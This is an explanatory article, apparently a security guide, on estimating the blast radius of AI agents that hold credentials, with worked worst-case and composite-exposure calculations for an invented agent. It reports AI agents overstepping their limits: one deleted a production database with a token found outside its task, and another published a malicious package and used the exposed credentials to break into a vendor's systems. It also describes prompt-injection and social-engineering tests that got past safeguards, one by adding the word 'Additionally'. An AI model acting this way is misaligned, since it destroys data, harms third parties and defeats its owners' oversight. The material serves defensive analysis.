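# Blast-radius analysis for AI agents that hold credentials across several services

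## Credentials, permissions and what blast radius means

Blast-radius analysis estimates, before anything goes wrong, how much damage someone could do with a given set of access rights. Security engineers apply it to employees' accounts, servers and software suppliers. It matters for AI agents because one agent often holds access rights to many services. The same agent may be able to read a company's email, change its source code, restart its cloud servers and issue refunds to its customers, and so can anyone who controls the agent.

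An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools, which are software functions the model can request, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A host program shows the model a list of tools. The model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the host carries it out. The host then adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop repeats.

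The model itself cannot log in anywhere. The host can search a company mailbox only because it holds a credential, which is anything a service accepts as proof of authority. The mail service checks that credential but not why the model made the request.

### The kinds of credential

The simplest credential in common use is the API key. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs can call, and the key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each call. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model sends a key with every request, and that firm bills the key's account. API keys usually stay valid until someone cancels them, and anyone with a copy can generally use it from any computer.

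Fixed keys are also the most common way to connect agents to tools, at least in published code. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites a count of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on API keys or personal access tokens, which are keys to one user's account. Only 8.5% use OAuth. The paper also cites a survey of GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

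OAuth lets an application act in someone's account without holding that person's password. Suppose a user wants a scheduling assistant to see her Google calendar. The assistant sends her to Google's sign-in page, and if she approves the access, Google issues tokens to the assistant. The assistant then presents an access token to the calendar service in place of her password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines an access token as a credential with attributes such as scope and lifetime. The scope lists the operations the token permits. Here it might let the assistant read calendar entries but not delete them or access her mailbox. Access tokens often last only about an hour, so Google can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

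A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications. Microsoft issues a new one at each use but does not revoke the old one at that point, so a stolen copy can keep working after the application has renewed its own. Microsoft also ties each refresh token to a user and an application, but not to a single resource, so one token yields access tokens for both mail and files if the application has permission for both.

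A cloud role is an identity in a cloud provider's access system, with attached permissions, that a program can take on. For example, a nightly backup program might take on a role that lets it read one database and write to one storage area. The provider then gives the program temporary keys that expire automatically, so nobody has to keep a permanent key on the machine. Because the permissions belong to the role, an administrator who adds permissions to it adds them for every program that can take it on.

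A secret store is a service that keeps passwords and keys and gives them to permitted identities. An online shop might keep its payment key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store, and let only the checkout program fetch it. This keeps the key out of the source code, but any identity that can read the store can do whatever the secrets inside allow. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), Microsoft has seen attackers use AI agents to search GitHub for leaked secrets and break into customers' Azure accounts with those that still worked. The agents then stole Key Vault secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services. In one case an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. Using one credential to obtain another is called credential chaining, and it can make a minor key as dangerous as the secrets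 it leads to.

### Why a new password may not end access

Changing a password, the usual response to a suspected break-in, may not disable a stolen OAuth token. An application using OAuth presents only the token, so a new password ends its access only if the provider also cancels the token. Providers differ on when they do this.

Microsoft distinguishes public clients, such as phone apps, from confidential clients, which run on a server and can store a secret securely. An agent hosted on a company's servers is typically a confidential client. Its refresh token remains valid when a user changes her own password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal, but a reset in the Microsoft Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center revokes the token. The reliable remedy is to revoke the refresh tokens directly, which both the user and an administrator can do.

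Google is stricter about mail. In 2016, Winser and Chun's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* announced that changing the password on a company account would revoke the tokens of applications that read the mailbox through Gmail scopes. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that this covers both access and refresh tokens, with exceptions for some Android and mail-program connections. The refresh token for a calendar-only grant remains valid after a password change, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page from Nylas, a firm that connects applications to mail and calendars.

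Whether a stolen OAuth token expires, and whether it survives a password reset, depends on the application and scope. *The modern attack chain* (Help Net Security, 2026), a commentary on two breaches, therefore overgeneralizes when it says that stolen tokens survive password resets and do not expire. An analyst who has not checked the provider's rules for a grant should assume that it survives a password reset.

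### Blast radius and probability

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as "the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach" before a new authorisation decision is necessary. For example, if an agent's credential lets it delete customer records but the database requires a manager's approval for each deletion, unapproved deletions are outside the radius. If one approval instead opens the database for the rest of the day, the radius includes every deletion the agent could make that day.

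For an agent, Jarmak counts everything the running process can actually use: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, delegated tokens and other services that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt changes the process's instructions but removes none of these capabilities.

Blast radius does not include how likely a mistake or compromise is. Jarmak separates what the agent could reach from what could reach the agent. Two agents that can pay out money from the same account under the same limit have the same blast radius, even if one reads only the company's own ledger and the other reads email from strangers. The agent that reads email is much more exposed to attack. Filtering out hostile messages would make a compromise less likely without changing the damage from a successful one, while lowering the payment limit would reduce the damage but not the likelihood.

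A risk assessment needs both reach and likelihood, but the evidence for reach is much stronger. An engineer can work out the reach from the permissions and test it by attempting a forbidden action and confirming that the service refuses. There is little evidence for the likelihood. Jarmak's evidence on containing agents consists of incident reports and accounts from individual organisations, which show how failures happen but cannot establish how often.

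Attackers also assess what credentials can reach. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's account of a campaign in October and November 2026. The operators told their agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach.

### Theft, steering and error

Someone who steals a credential from an agent can use it without the agent. This happened to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. An attacker found an exposed dashboard for one of METR's agents and prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR estimated would have been worth about $600,000. Because the attacker was using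 the key directly, someone had to cancel it to stop the spending, and switching off the agent would not have helped.

An attacker can also use an agent's credentials without stealing them, by steering the agent. The typical method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act for the attacker. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize the morning's mail, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the contracts folder to an outside address.

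IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes a test of a closely related attack. Okta, which sells login software, ran the test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging services. The testers played an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account, and they gradually persuaded the agent that the user understood the risks. They had it display an OAuth token in a terminal window on the user's computer, which Telegram could not show. They then reset the agent, which erased its record of what it had just done, and told it to take a screenshot, which brought the token into the chat. The commands came through a hijacked chat account rather than planted text, so this was not strictly prompt injection. But the test shows an agent using its owner's access for somebody else, with no software flaw in the services that granted the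 access.

Credentials can be misused without an attacker. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a 2026 incident in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during an evaluation, found setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent software package. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security scanner that installed it exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter a security vendor's infrastructure. An inventory of the credentials the agent held at the start would have missed this part of the damage.

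The receiving service may be unable to tell these cases apart because each request carries a valid credential. *Agent Authenticator* lists this among the recurring failures in agent incidents, where services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human user. The attacker's reach can differ, though, because someone who steals one credential gets only the access it grants, while someone who steers the agent can use every credential available to it.

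### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard advice for limiting such damage is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

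Jarmak applies the principle to agents by limiting how long permissions last and by separating reading from writing. An agent that investigates a failed software release can read the logs and the configuration, but it needs a separate permission to restore the previous version. That permission covers only that operation and expires after use. If permissions are too strict, the agent sees too little and reasons from incomplete information. Jarmak cites one organisation that reported this problem in its account of a year of agent deployments. Read access is also a risk, because an agent can disclose anything it can read.

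Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, but a program can also go wrong by using legitimate authority for the wrong party. The classic example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

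Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that one party tricks into using another's authority. Hardy notes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the permission. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would write debugging output using a capability from the user, who had none for the billing file.

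Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted text borrows the human user's authority. An inbox is a good example because the agent has permission to read it and strangers can put text into it. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email in one context, whereas a programmer can specify which authority goes with which of a compiler's files. As Jarmak points out, the model cannot recognise hostile text by checking whether the text affected its behaviour, because legitimate evidence affects its behaviour too.

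Least privilege, which limits a program to the permissions its job requires, is also harder to apply to agents. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so an administrator can fit its permissions to that work. A general-purpose agent gets a different task each time and chooses its own steps, which tempts its owner to grant whatever any future task might need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes expanding and contracting an agent's authority to suit the task, within fixed ceilings. It treats the model and everything in its context as potentially adversarial, so the limits are meant to hold "regardless of the agent's behaviour". They depend on trusting the system that issues credentials and the services that enforce their scopes.

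Blast-radius analysis needs the same assumption, even for an agent with a spotless record. An engineer can often read a conventional program's code to see which of its permissions it will use. An agent's next step depends on the text in its context, which may include an email written after the analysis. A thousand uneventful runs show only how the agent handled those inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that design errors that create unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use does not include attempts to exercise those paths.

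Completing a task is also weak evidence that an agent acted safely. Jarmak cites a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which 20 combinations of model and host software each attempted 328 office-style tasks with deliberately introduced risks. Of the 6,560 runs, 66.22% finished the task but also triggered a predefined sign of unsafe behaviour. An operator who checked only whether the tasks got done would have counted those runs as successes. Because the risks were added for the test, the percentage is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm at work.

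Working out what an agent may do can also take several steps. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access a certain file. The answer depends on whether he has access now, then on whether he can change the list of people who have access, and then on whether he can change who controls that list. The same checks apply to an agent with an administrator's token, and its blast radius includes the power to grant itself new permissions, even if it has never used that power.

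## Writing the worst case for one credential

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live production database in nine seconds. Jarmak, who doesn't name the company, reports that nobody could recover the backups because the credential that gave access to the database also gave access to them. Her source is a Reddit post about an agent that wiped a database at Railway, a hosting company. Those details match an incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates that incident to 24 April.

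In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an incident involving the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage at Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

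Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in its API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

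Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority, but *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists narrower types that the company already offered, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and the token in this incident covered the whole account. A narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular operations only for OAuth, so a project token that could manage production domains may also have been able to delete the production volume.

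The accounts also differ on recovery, because they were written at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could restore the data. Abdelwahab, writing later, reports that Railway recovered all of it. Railway keeps its own offsite copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The data survived, contrary to Jarmak's account, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's help.

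The token was meant for changing domains, but it could also delete the company's records. Anyone at PocketOS could have found this out before the agent did by checking what Railway allowed the token's holder to do.

### A read-only token that published private files

A read-only credential can still do damage. On 6 July 2026 the security firm Noma disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a preview product in which an AI agent responds to events in a code repository. mcp.directory's *GitLost* cites Noma's *GitLost: How We Tricked GitHub's AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* as the original disclosure. Noma's test agent started work whenever someone assigned an issue, which is a request or bug report attached to a repository. It could read a private repository in the same account and post a public comment.

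Noma's researchers wrote a public issue that looked like a message from a sales executive with three questions. The third asked for the contents of a file in the private repository. The agent answered all three in a public comment. Its safeguards blocked the third request when it came alone, but not when it began with the word "Additionally". Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories, so the test had no outside victim.

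Several developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub, because the researchers had given the agent a broad token themselves, against GitHub's advice. They were right about the token, since the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository and a separate credential gave access to the private one. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that the open question is how many organisations have the same arrangement, for which it offers a guess rather than a count.

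The dispute over blame does not affect the worst case. An agent that reads strangers' text, holds a token for private files and can post in public may publish any of those files. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a technology executive who advises treating everything in such repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public". Before GitLost, Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had described a demonstration in which a public issue led an agent to expose the names of a user's private repositories.

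### Listing the credentials

A worst-case statement is a sentence that names the credential, the action, the object, the amount, how long detection would take and whether anyone can undo the harm. Writing one for each credential requires a complete list, which Jarmak advises compiling from the running process rather than the architecture diagram. At PocketOS, the credential that mattered was a domain token that nobody had assigned to the agent, so a list of assigned credentials would have omitted it.

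Agents also leave keys in files as they work. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes how this happens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer approves a command and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. The security firm Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. The secrets included a database vendor's administrator-level cloud key and a working token for Square, a payment service. Apiiro counted only files that developers had published by accident, but an agent can also read secrets in private files on its machine.

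Automated scanners do not find all secrets. According to Apiiro, common scanning tools look for recognisable key formats and often miss a password typed into an ordinary command. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and the notes agents write for later sessions. An analyst should therefore search these places by hand as well as run a scanner.

The list should include credentials that the agent borrows. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated build systems, notes that an agent in such a system inherits a GitHub token from the job that started it. On an employee's laptop, an agent may be able to use the employee's personal login. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees who asked an agent to verify a correction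 to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots there that showed a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team did not notice, because the account was outside its GitHub organisation.

### Reading the permissions granted

For each credential on the list, the analyst checks what the service permits its holder to do. A log of past use is a poor substitute because it shows only the permissions that have been used. If PocketOS had used its token only for the purpose Crane describes, the log up to 24 April would have contained only domain changes.

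Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. The figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, by way of a blog post announcing new Microsoft security products. Microsoft had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, and the figure doesn't show how many of the unused permissions are dangerous. Still, it suggests that an analyst who relied on usage logs would miss most of what an account can do.

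*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, which Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, reports that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Workflows are automated jobs, such as running tests whenever someone changes the code. The 99.8% figure is the stronger of the two because it comes from academic researchers and covers a large sample. Both figures are several years old, however, and neither measures AI agents.

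A more recent figure does concern agents, though it measures which tools they choose rather than which permissions they hold. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang and colleagues gave 11 agents 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have done the job. Six of the agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases. An agent may therefore use a permission it has never needed, even without an attacker.

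*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* gives an example of the gap between the access an agent has and the access its task needs. A developer connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of personal token that covers all repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer can open. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

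Documentation can be wrong or out of date, so the analyst should also test the credential's limits. Jarmak's test for an agent with a temporary, stronger permission is to confirm that the intended action succeeds and that neighbouring destructive actions fail. The analyst should run it on something disposable in case a destructive action succeeds.

### Finding the most harmful action

A credential often has hundreds of permissions. Sorting them into reading, writing, deleting, sending, spending and granting access makes it harder to overlook a whole kind of damage. For each kind, the analyst finds the most harmful action the credential allows. If two of these actions can happen together, such as copying files and then deleting them, the worst-case statement should name both because the losses add up.

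Write access needs particular care, because a service may run whatever someone writes to it. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen tokens to add a small workflow to every repository each token could open. GitHub ran the workflow automatically, and it printed the repository's secrets into a log that the attacker downloaded. The security firm Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches (separate lines of work within a repository) that the attacker had planted through over 850 compromised accounts. GitHub holds suspicious workflows for approval in public repositories, but not in private ones.

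An analyst who records such a token only as "can edit code" misses that its holder can also run code and read secrets. The direct worst case includes exposing those secrets and having to replace them. Using the secrets to enter another service is credential chaining, and the resulting damage counts toward the agent's combined exposure.

Sending covers any action that shows information to somebody new, including posting a public comment or creating a public repository. "Create a repository" therefore belongs under sending as well as writing, because the repository can be public. The agents that published internal screenshots did so without an attacker's involvement. GitHub accepts image attachments for code reviews only through its website, and the agents worked from a command line, so some of them posted the pictures in public repositories where reviewers could see them. The security firm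 Glow Labs found more than 13,000 images from developers at over 300 organisations.

Spending includes purchases, refunds and the use of paid services. Granting includes creating tokens, inviting users and changing anyone's permissions. If a credential allows granting, the statement should include a warning that the holder may be able to widen the credential's reach.

### Amount, detection and recovery

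Financial losses are the easiest to estimate, because the total is the rate of loss multiplied by the time before someone stops it. The thief who used METR's model key kept spending for weeks, and a lower spending limit or an earlier alarm would have reduced the loss. For data, the analyst can multiply the number of people affected by the cost of notifying and compensating each one. Both estimates may be rough, but a colleague can check a dollar figure against contracts and bills. The weighted severity scores that some published schemes use are harder to check.

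Time to detection ends when someone other than the agent would notice and cut off the access, because a company should not count on the agent to report itself. Nor should it assume that anyone will notice. The billing screenshots were still online when Glow Labs contacted the manufacturer. In the GitHub token campaign, the attacker's tool deleted each workflow's run record seconds after downloading the log.

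Recovery depends partly on how soon someone notices the damage. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so 48 hours would have been enough. But if an agent deleted a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would have passed. The worst-case statement should call a deletion reversible only if someone would notice it before the deadline for undoing it.

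Backups need a similar check. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to the agent be able to delete, alter or replace backups, or shorten their retention period. A separate read-only display can still show the agent when the last backup succeeded. An analyst should also find out whether anyone has successfully restored a backup, because an untested one may not work.

With this information, the analyst can write something more useful than "The Railway token could affect production." That sentence is true, but it gives an engineer no reason to act on this token before any other. A usable statement, written before the incident, would have been:

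*With the Railway token kept for domain changes, whoever controls the agent can delete the production volume and the backups inside it in one request, losing three months of bookings; staff would notice within minutes, but could not restore the data without Railway's help.*

A reader of this version can see what to change. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company, or removed the token from the file and entered it by hand for each domain change. Either step would have been a small burden compared with the outage, which OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts at 30 hours.

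### An invented agent with five credentials

Real incidents rarely come with complete figures, so the calculation is easier to follow with an invented agent. The agent works for a company that sells stock-control software to 2,000 shops. It sorts customers' email, fixes bugs, investigates faults, posts updates for staff and refunds customers who were overcharged. It holds a credential for each job. All losses are in thousands of dollars.

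| Credential | Intended job | What the service permits | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Sort customers' email | Read everything in one shared mailbox | 200 |
| Repository token | Fix bugs | Read, change and delete code in every repository | 300 |
| Cloud role | Read logs | Read all logs and every secret in the secret store | 50 |
| Chat token | Post updates | Post in any channel, including the command that approves a deployment | 100 |
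| Payments key | Refund overcharges | Issue refunds up to 10 a day | 20 |

The shared mailbox is not the recovery address for any account, so nobody can use it to reset a password elsewhere. The company has searched it and found no passwords or keys. The repositories and their workflows contain no secrets either, which the company checked because write access was enough to extract secrets in cases like the GitHub token campaign. Deploying new code to the live service requires an approval command in the company's chat.

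The five worst-case statements cover direct reach only, meaning what each credential permits without the use of another:

- **Mailbox token.** Whoever controls the agent can copy every message in the shared mailbox, costing 200; the company would notice at its monthly access review, up to 30 days later, and cannot recall the copies.
- **Repository token.** Whoever controls the agent can publish the company's private code and delete every branch, costing 300; engineers would notice on the next working day and could restore a separate copy up to two weeks old, but could not make the published code private again.
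- **Cloud role.** Whoever controls the agent can copy the service's logs, including customers' sales data, costing 50; the company would notice within 30 days and cannot recall the copies. The role can also read every secret, and this figure excludes whatever those secrets permit.
- **Chat token.** Whoever controls the agent can approve a release that engineers have prepared but not finished testing, causing an outage that costs 100; staff would notice within an hour and could restore the previous version the same day, but could not recover the compensation owed to customers.
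- **Payments key.** Whoever controls the agent can send false refunds to accomplices who are customers, costing 20; the finance team would notice within two days and cannot retrieve the money.

For the mailbox, the company allows $100 to notify and compensate each of its 2,000 customers, or $200,000 in total. The repository figure includes $200,000 to replace two weeks of work by 20 engineers, at $5,000 per engineer per week, and $100,000 for an outside security review of the newly public code. The cloud role's $50,000 is a penalty that the company's largest customer wrote into its contract for disclosing sales data. For the outage, the company would have to credit each customer $50, or $100,000 in total.

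The payments figure is the daily cap of 10 multiplied by two days, or 20. This is correct only if the payment company applies the cap to any 24-hour period. If the cap resets at midnight, an attacker who starts just before midnight can use three daily caps within the two days, which raises the loss to 30.

The repository token can also be used to plant hostile code, but not to release it to customers. Someone must first approve the deployment, and Jarmak defines the blast radius as ending where a new authorisation is needed. For the same reason, the chat statement leaves out a message that tricks an employee into making a payment. These exclusions apply only when each token is considered alone. The agent's combined exposure is larger because it holds both the token that changes the code and the token that approves the deployment.

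### Why the worst case is not always total loss

Critics can object that a sufficiently pessimistic analyst will reach the same worst case for every credential. A stolen mailbox might reveal something that ruins the company, and a false refund might start a scandal. If every entry on the list is "total loss", an engineer cannot use the list to decide which credential to restrict first.

The analyst starts with everything the credential permits and lowers the worst-case figure only for limits enforced outside the agent. The refund cap qualifies because the payment company rejects any larger request, regardless of who sends it or why. The mailbox token's read-only scope also qualifies. With the refund cap, the worst case for the payments key is 20 rather than the company's entire bank balance.

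Instructions to the agent do not limit the worst case. Crane writes that PocketOS had configured its project with explicit safety rules, and that Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands, yet the agent deleted the volume. A model's tendency to refuse suspicious requests does not limit the worst case either, since adding one word was enough to get past it in Noma's test. These measures are worth keeping because they make the worst case less likely, but they do not reduce the damage it would do.

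Human approval is harder to classify. A service that refuses to act until a person approves enforces a limit outside the agent, but people may approve without looking closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex. She recommends asking reviewers to approve a whole operation and showing them its target and expected effect. An analyst can reasonably count that kind of approval as a limit, as long as the agent holds no credential that would let it approve its own requests.

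Some services offer no narrow permissions. The Reddit poster whom Jarmak cites asked how to separate destructive requests from legitimate ones at Railway, and found no satisfactory answer short of having a person approve each call. Jarmak suggests putting a small program between the agent and the service. For PocketOS, such a program could have held the token and let the agent only add or remove domains. This would have restricted the agent even though Railway did not offer that restriction, as long as the agent could not read the token or bypass the program.

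The remaining uncertainty is in the assumptions, and the analyst should write each one beside the figure it supports. One assumption for the repository token is that engineers would lose two weeks of work. They might recover much of it from copies on their own computers, but nobody has tested this, so the figure excludes any such recovery. The assumption for the payments key is that the finance team compares refunds with complaints every two days. If the employee who does this goes on leave for a month and nobody takes over, the loss rises from 20 to 300, the same as for the repository token.

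Writing down the assumptions also makes it clear when a figure needs revising. If the company raises its refund cap from 10 to 50 a day for the holiday season, the payments key's worst case becomes 100, even though the agent and its key haven't changed. Jarmak recommends repeating the permission tests after any change to a role, a scope or a tool. A change by the provider is also a reason to revise the figure. Railway's 48-hour undo period made accidental deletion much less harmful for its customers, but it did not narrow what an account-wide token can read.

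## Computing what several credentials reach together

The invented agent's five worst-case statements add up to $670,000. An attacker who controls the agent could do far more damage by using the stored secrets and releasing hostile code to customers, both of which the statements leave out.

The composite exposure is the set of harmful outcomes an agent can reach with its credentials, alone or in combination, with each outcome counted once. An analyst can compute it on paper if the agent has only a few credentials.

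### Applying rules until nothing new appears

The analyst begins by writing rules of the form "with these, one can obtain that". The invented agent's company keeps two secrets in its store: the database administrator's password and a payments key with no refund cap. The agent's cloud role, which the company meant only for reading logs, can fetch both. So can the deployment role, a separate cloud role under which newly deployed code runs. This gives three rules:

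- With the log role, one can obtain the administrator's password and the unrestricted payments key.
- With the repository token and the chat token together, one can obtain the deployment role.
- With the deployment role, one can obtain the administrator's password and the unrestricted payments key.

The calculation has four steps:

1. List everything the agent holds.
2. Go through the rules. If the list contains everything a rule requires, add whatever the rule provides.
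3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass adds nothing.
4. Write down every harmful outcome that the items on the list permit, remove duplicates, and add up the losses.

A rule P → q means that someone who holds every item in the set P can obtain the item q. If H is the set of items obtained so far, each pass replaces H with H ∪ {q : P → q is a rule and P ⊆ H}. The calculation ends when a pass leaves H unchanged.

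*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) describes essentially this procedure for computer networks. Its items are facts, such as "the attacker has a user account on host 2", and its rules are exploits, known ways of abusing software flaws. The method also records the pass in which each fact first becomes true, which shows how many steps an attacker must chain together. For the invented agent, the administrator's password appears in the first pass because the log role can read it directly. Without the log role, it would appear in the second, after the deployment role.

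### Why the calculation ends

Every pass except the last adds at least one item, and no pass removes any. The invented agent starts with five credentials and can gain at most three more items, the two secrets and the deployment role. At most three passes can therefore add something, and one more confirms that nothing is left to add. Ammann and colleagues show that, in general, the number of passes cannot exceed the number of facts, and the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of exploits times the square of the number of facts.

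This argument works only if gaining access never removes access, an assumption known as monotonicity. An attacker can copy a database and then delete it, so both losses belong in the total, even though deleting it first would prevent the copying. Ammann and colleagues discuss an attack that crashes the login service through which the attacker broke in. They treat the service as still available, because by then the attacker controls the whole machine and can usually restart it.

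Access that expires belongs on the list too. A temporary cloud key may last only an hour, but that can be enough to copy a database.

Monotonicity is less realistic when defenders respond. Ammann and colleagues do not model an attacker who gets caught and loses access. If the finance team noticed false refunds after two days and the company canceled all the agent's credentials, an attacker who had not yet copied the mailbox could no longer do so. The composite exposure is therefore the most an attacker could do with the listed access if nobody intervened.

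### What joint rules add

The deployment rule is a joint rule, meaning that it needs two or more credentials at once. An analyst who examines credentials one at a time will miss it, because neither the repository token nor the chat token is sufficient alone. The chat token is especially easy to overlook because it opens no database and changes no code. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this kind of authority gatekeeping. An agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it, and an ordinary permission review may not record that power.

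The calculation starts with everything the agent holds, so it doesn't have to test the joint rules on every combination of credentials. The full set reaches everything that any smaller combination could reach, because an extra credential never prevents a rule from applying. Testing every combination would be manageable for five credentials, which have 31 combinations, but 20 credentials have more than a million.

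Each alternative way to gain the same access needs its own rule. If an engineer's web login could also approve a deployment, the analyst would add a rule that combines the repository token with that login. Ammann and colleagues also handle "or" by splitting one exploit into several, so that "and" joins all the conditions in each rule.

Some graphs cannot express joint rules because each arrow means "whoever controls this can control that" and starts from a single item. A search along such arrows would never get from the repository token to the deployment role. The analyst can solve this by adding an item called "repository token and chat token", but only after noticing that the combination matters.

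### The invented agent in three states

The two secrets allow three new kinds of harm, measured in thousands of dollars as before. An attacker with the administrator's password can copy the customer database, at a cost of 2,000, and delete it and its backups, at a cost of 3,000. The unrestricted payments key allows fraud of up to 500. The database figures leave out costs already counted in the direct losses, such as notifying customers about the mailbox. The 500 is the most the payments account could lose by any method, so it includes the 20 that the agent could take with its capped key.

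At first, the log role can read the secret store. Its separate reach, including its own chains, is 5,550, made up of 50 for the logs and 5,500 for the secrets. Adding the separate reaches of the other four credentials gives 6,170. The composite exposure is 6,150 because the refund loss of 20 is already included in the 500.

The company then removes the log role's permission to read secrets. The composite exposure does not change, even though the separate reaches now sum to only 670. In the first pass, the repository and chat tokens together provide the deployment role. In the second pass, that role provides the password and the payments key. An attacker can plant code that reads the secret store, approve its release in the company's chat, and wait for the code to send back the secrets.

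Finally, the company moves the approval step to the deployment service. An engineer using a login that the agent does not hold must approve any release containing code written with the agent's token. The repository token cannot change the settings that enforce this. The joint rule no longer applies, and the composite exposure falls to 670.

| Credential | At first | Log role cannot read secrets | Person also approves the agent's code |
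|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mailbox token | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Repository token | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Log role | 5,550 | 50 | 50 |
| Chat token | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payments key | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Sum of separate reaches** | **6,170** | **670** | **670** |
| **Composite exposure** | **6,150** | **6,150** | **670** |

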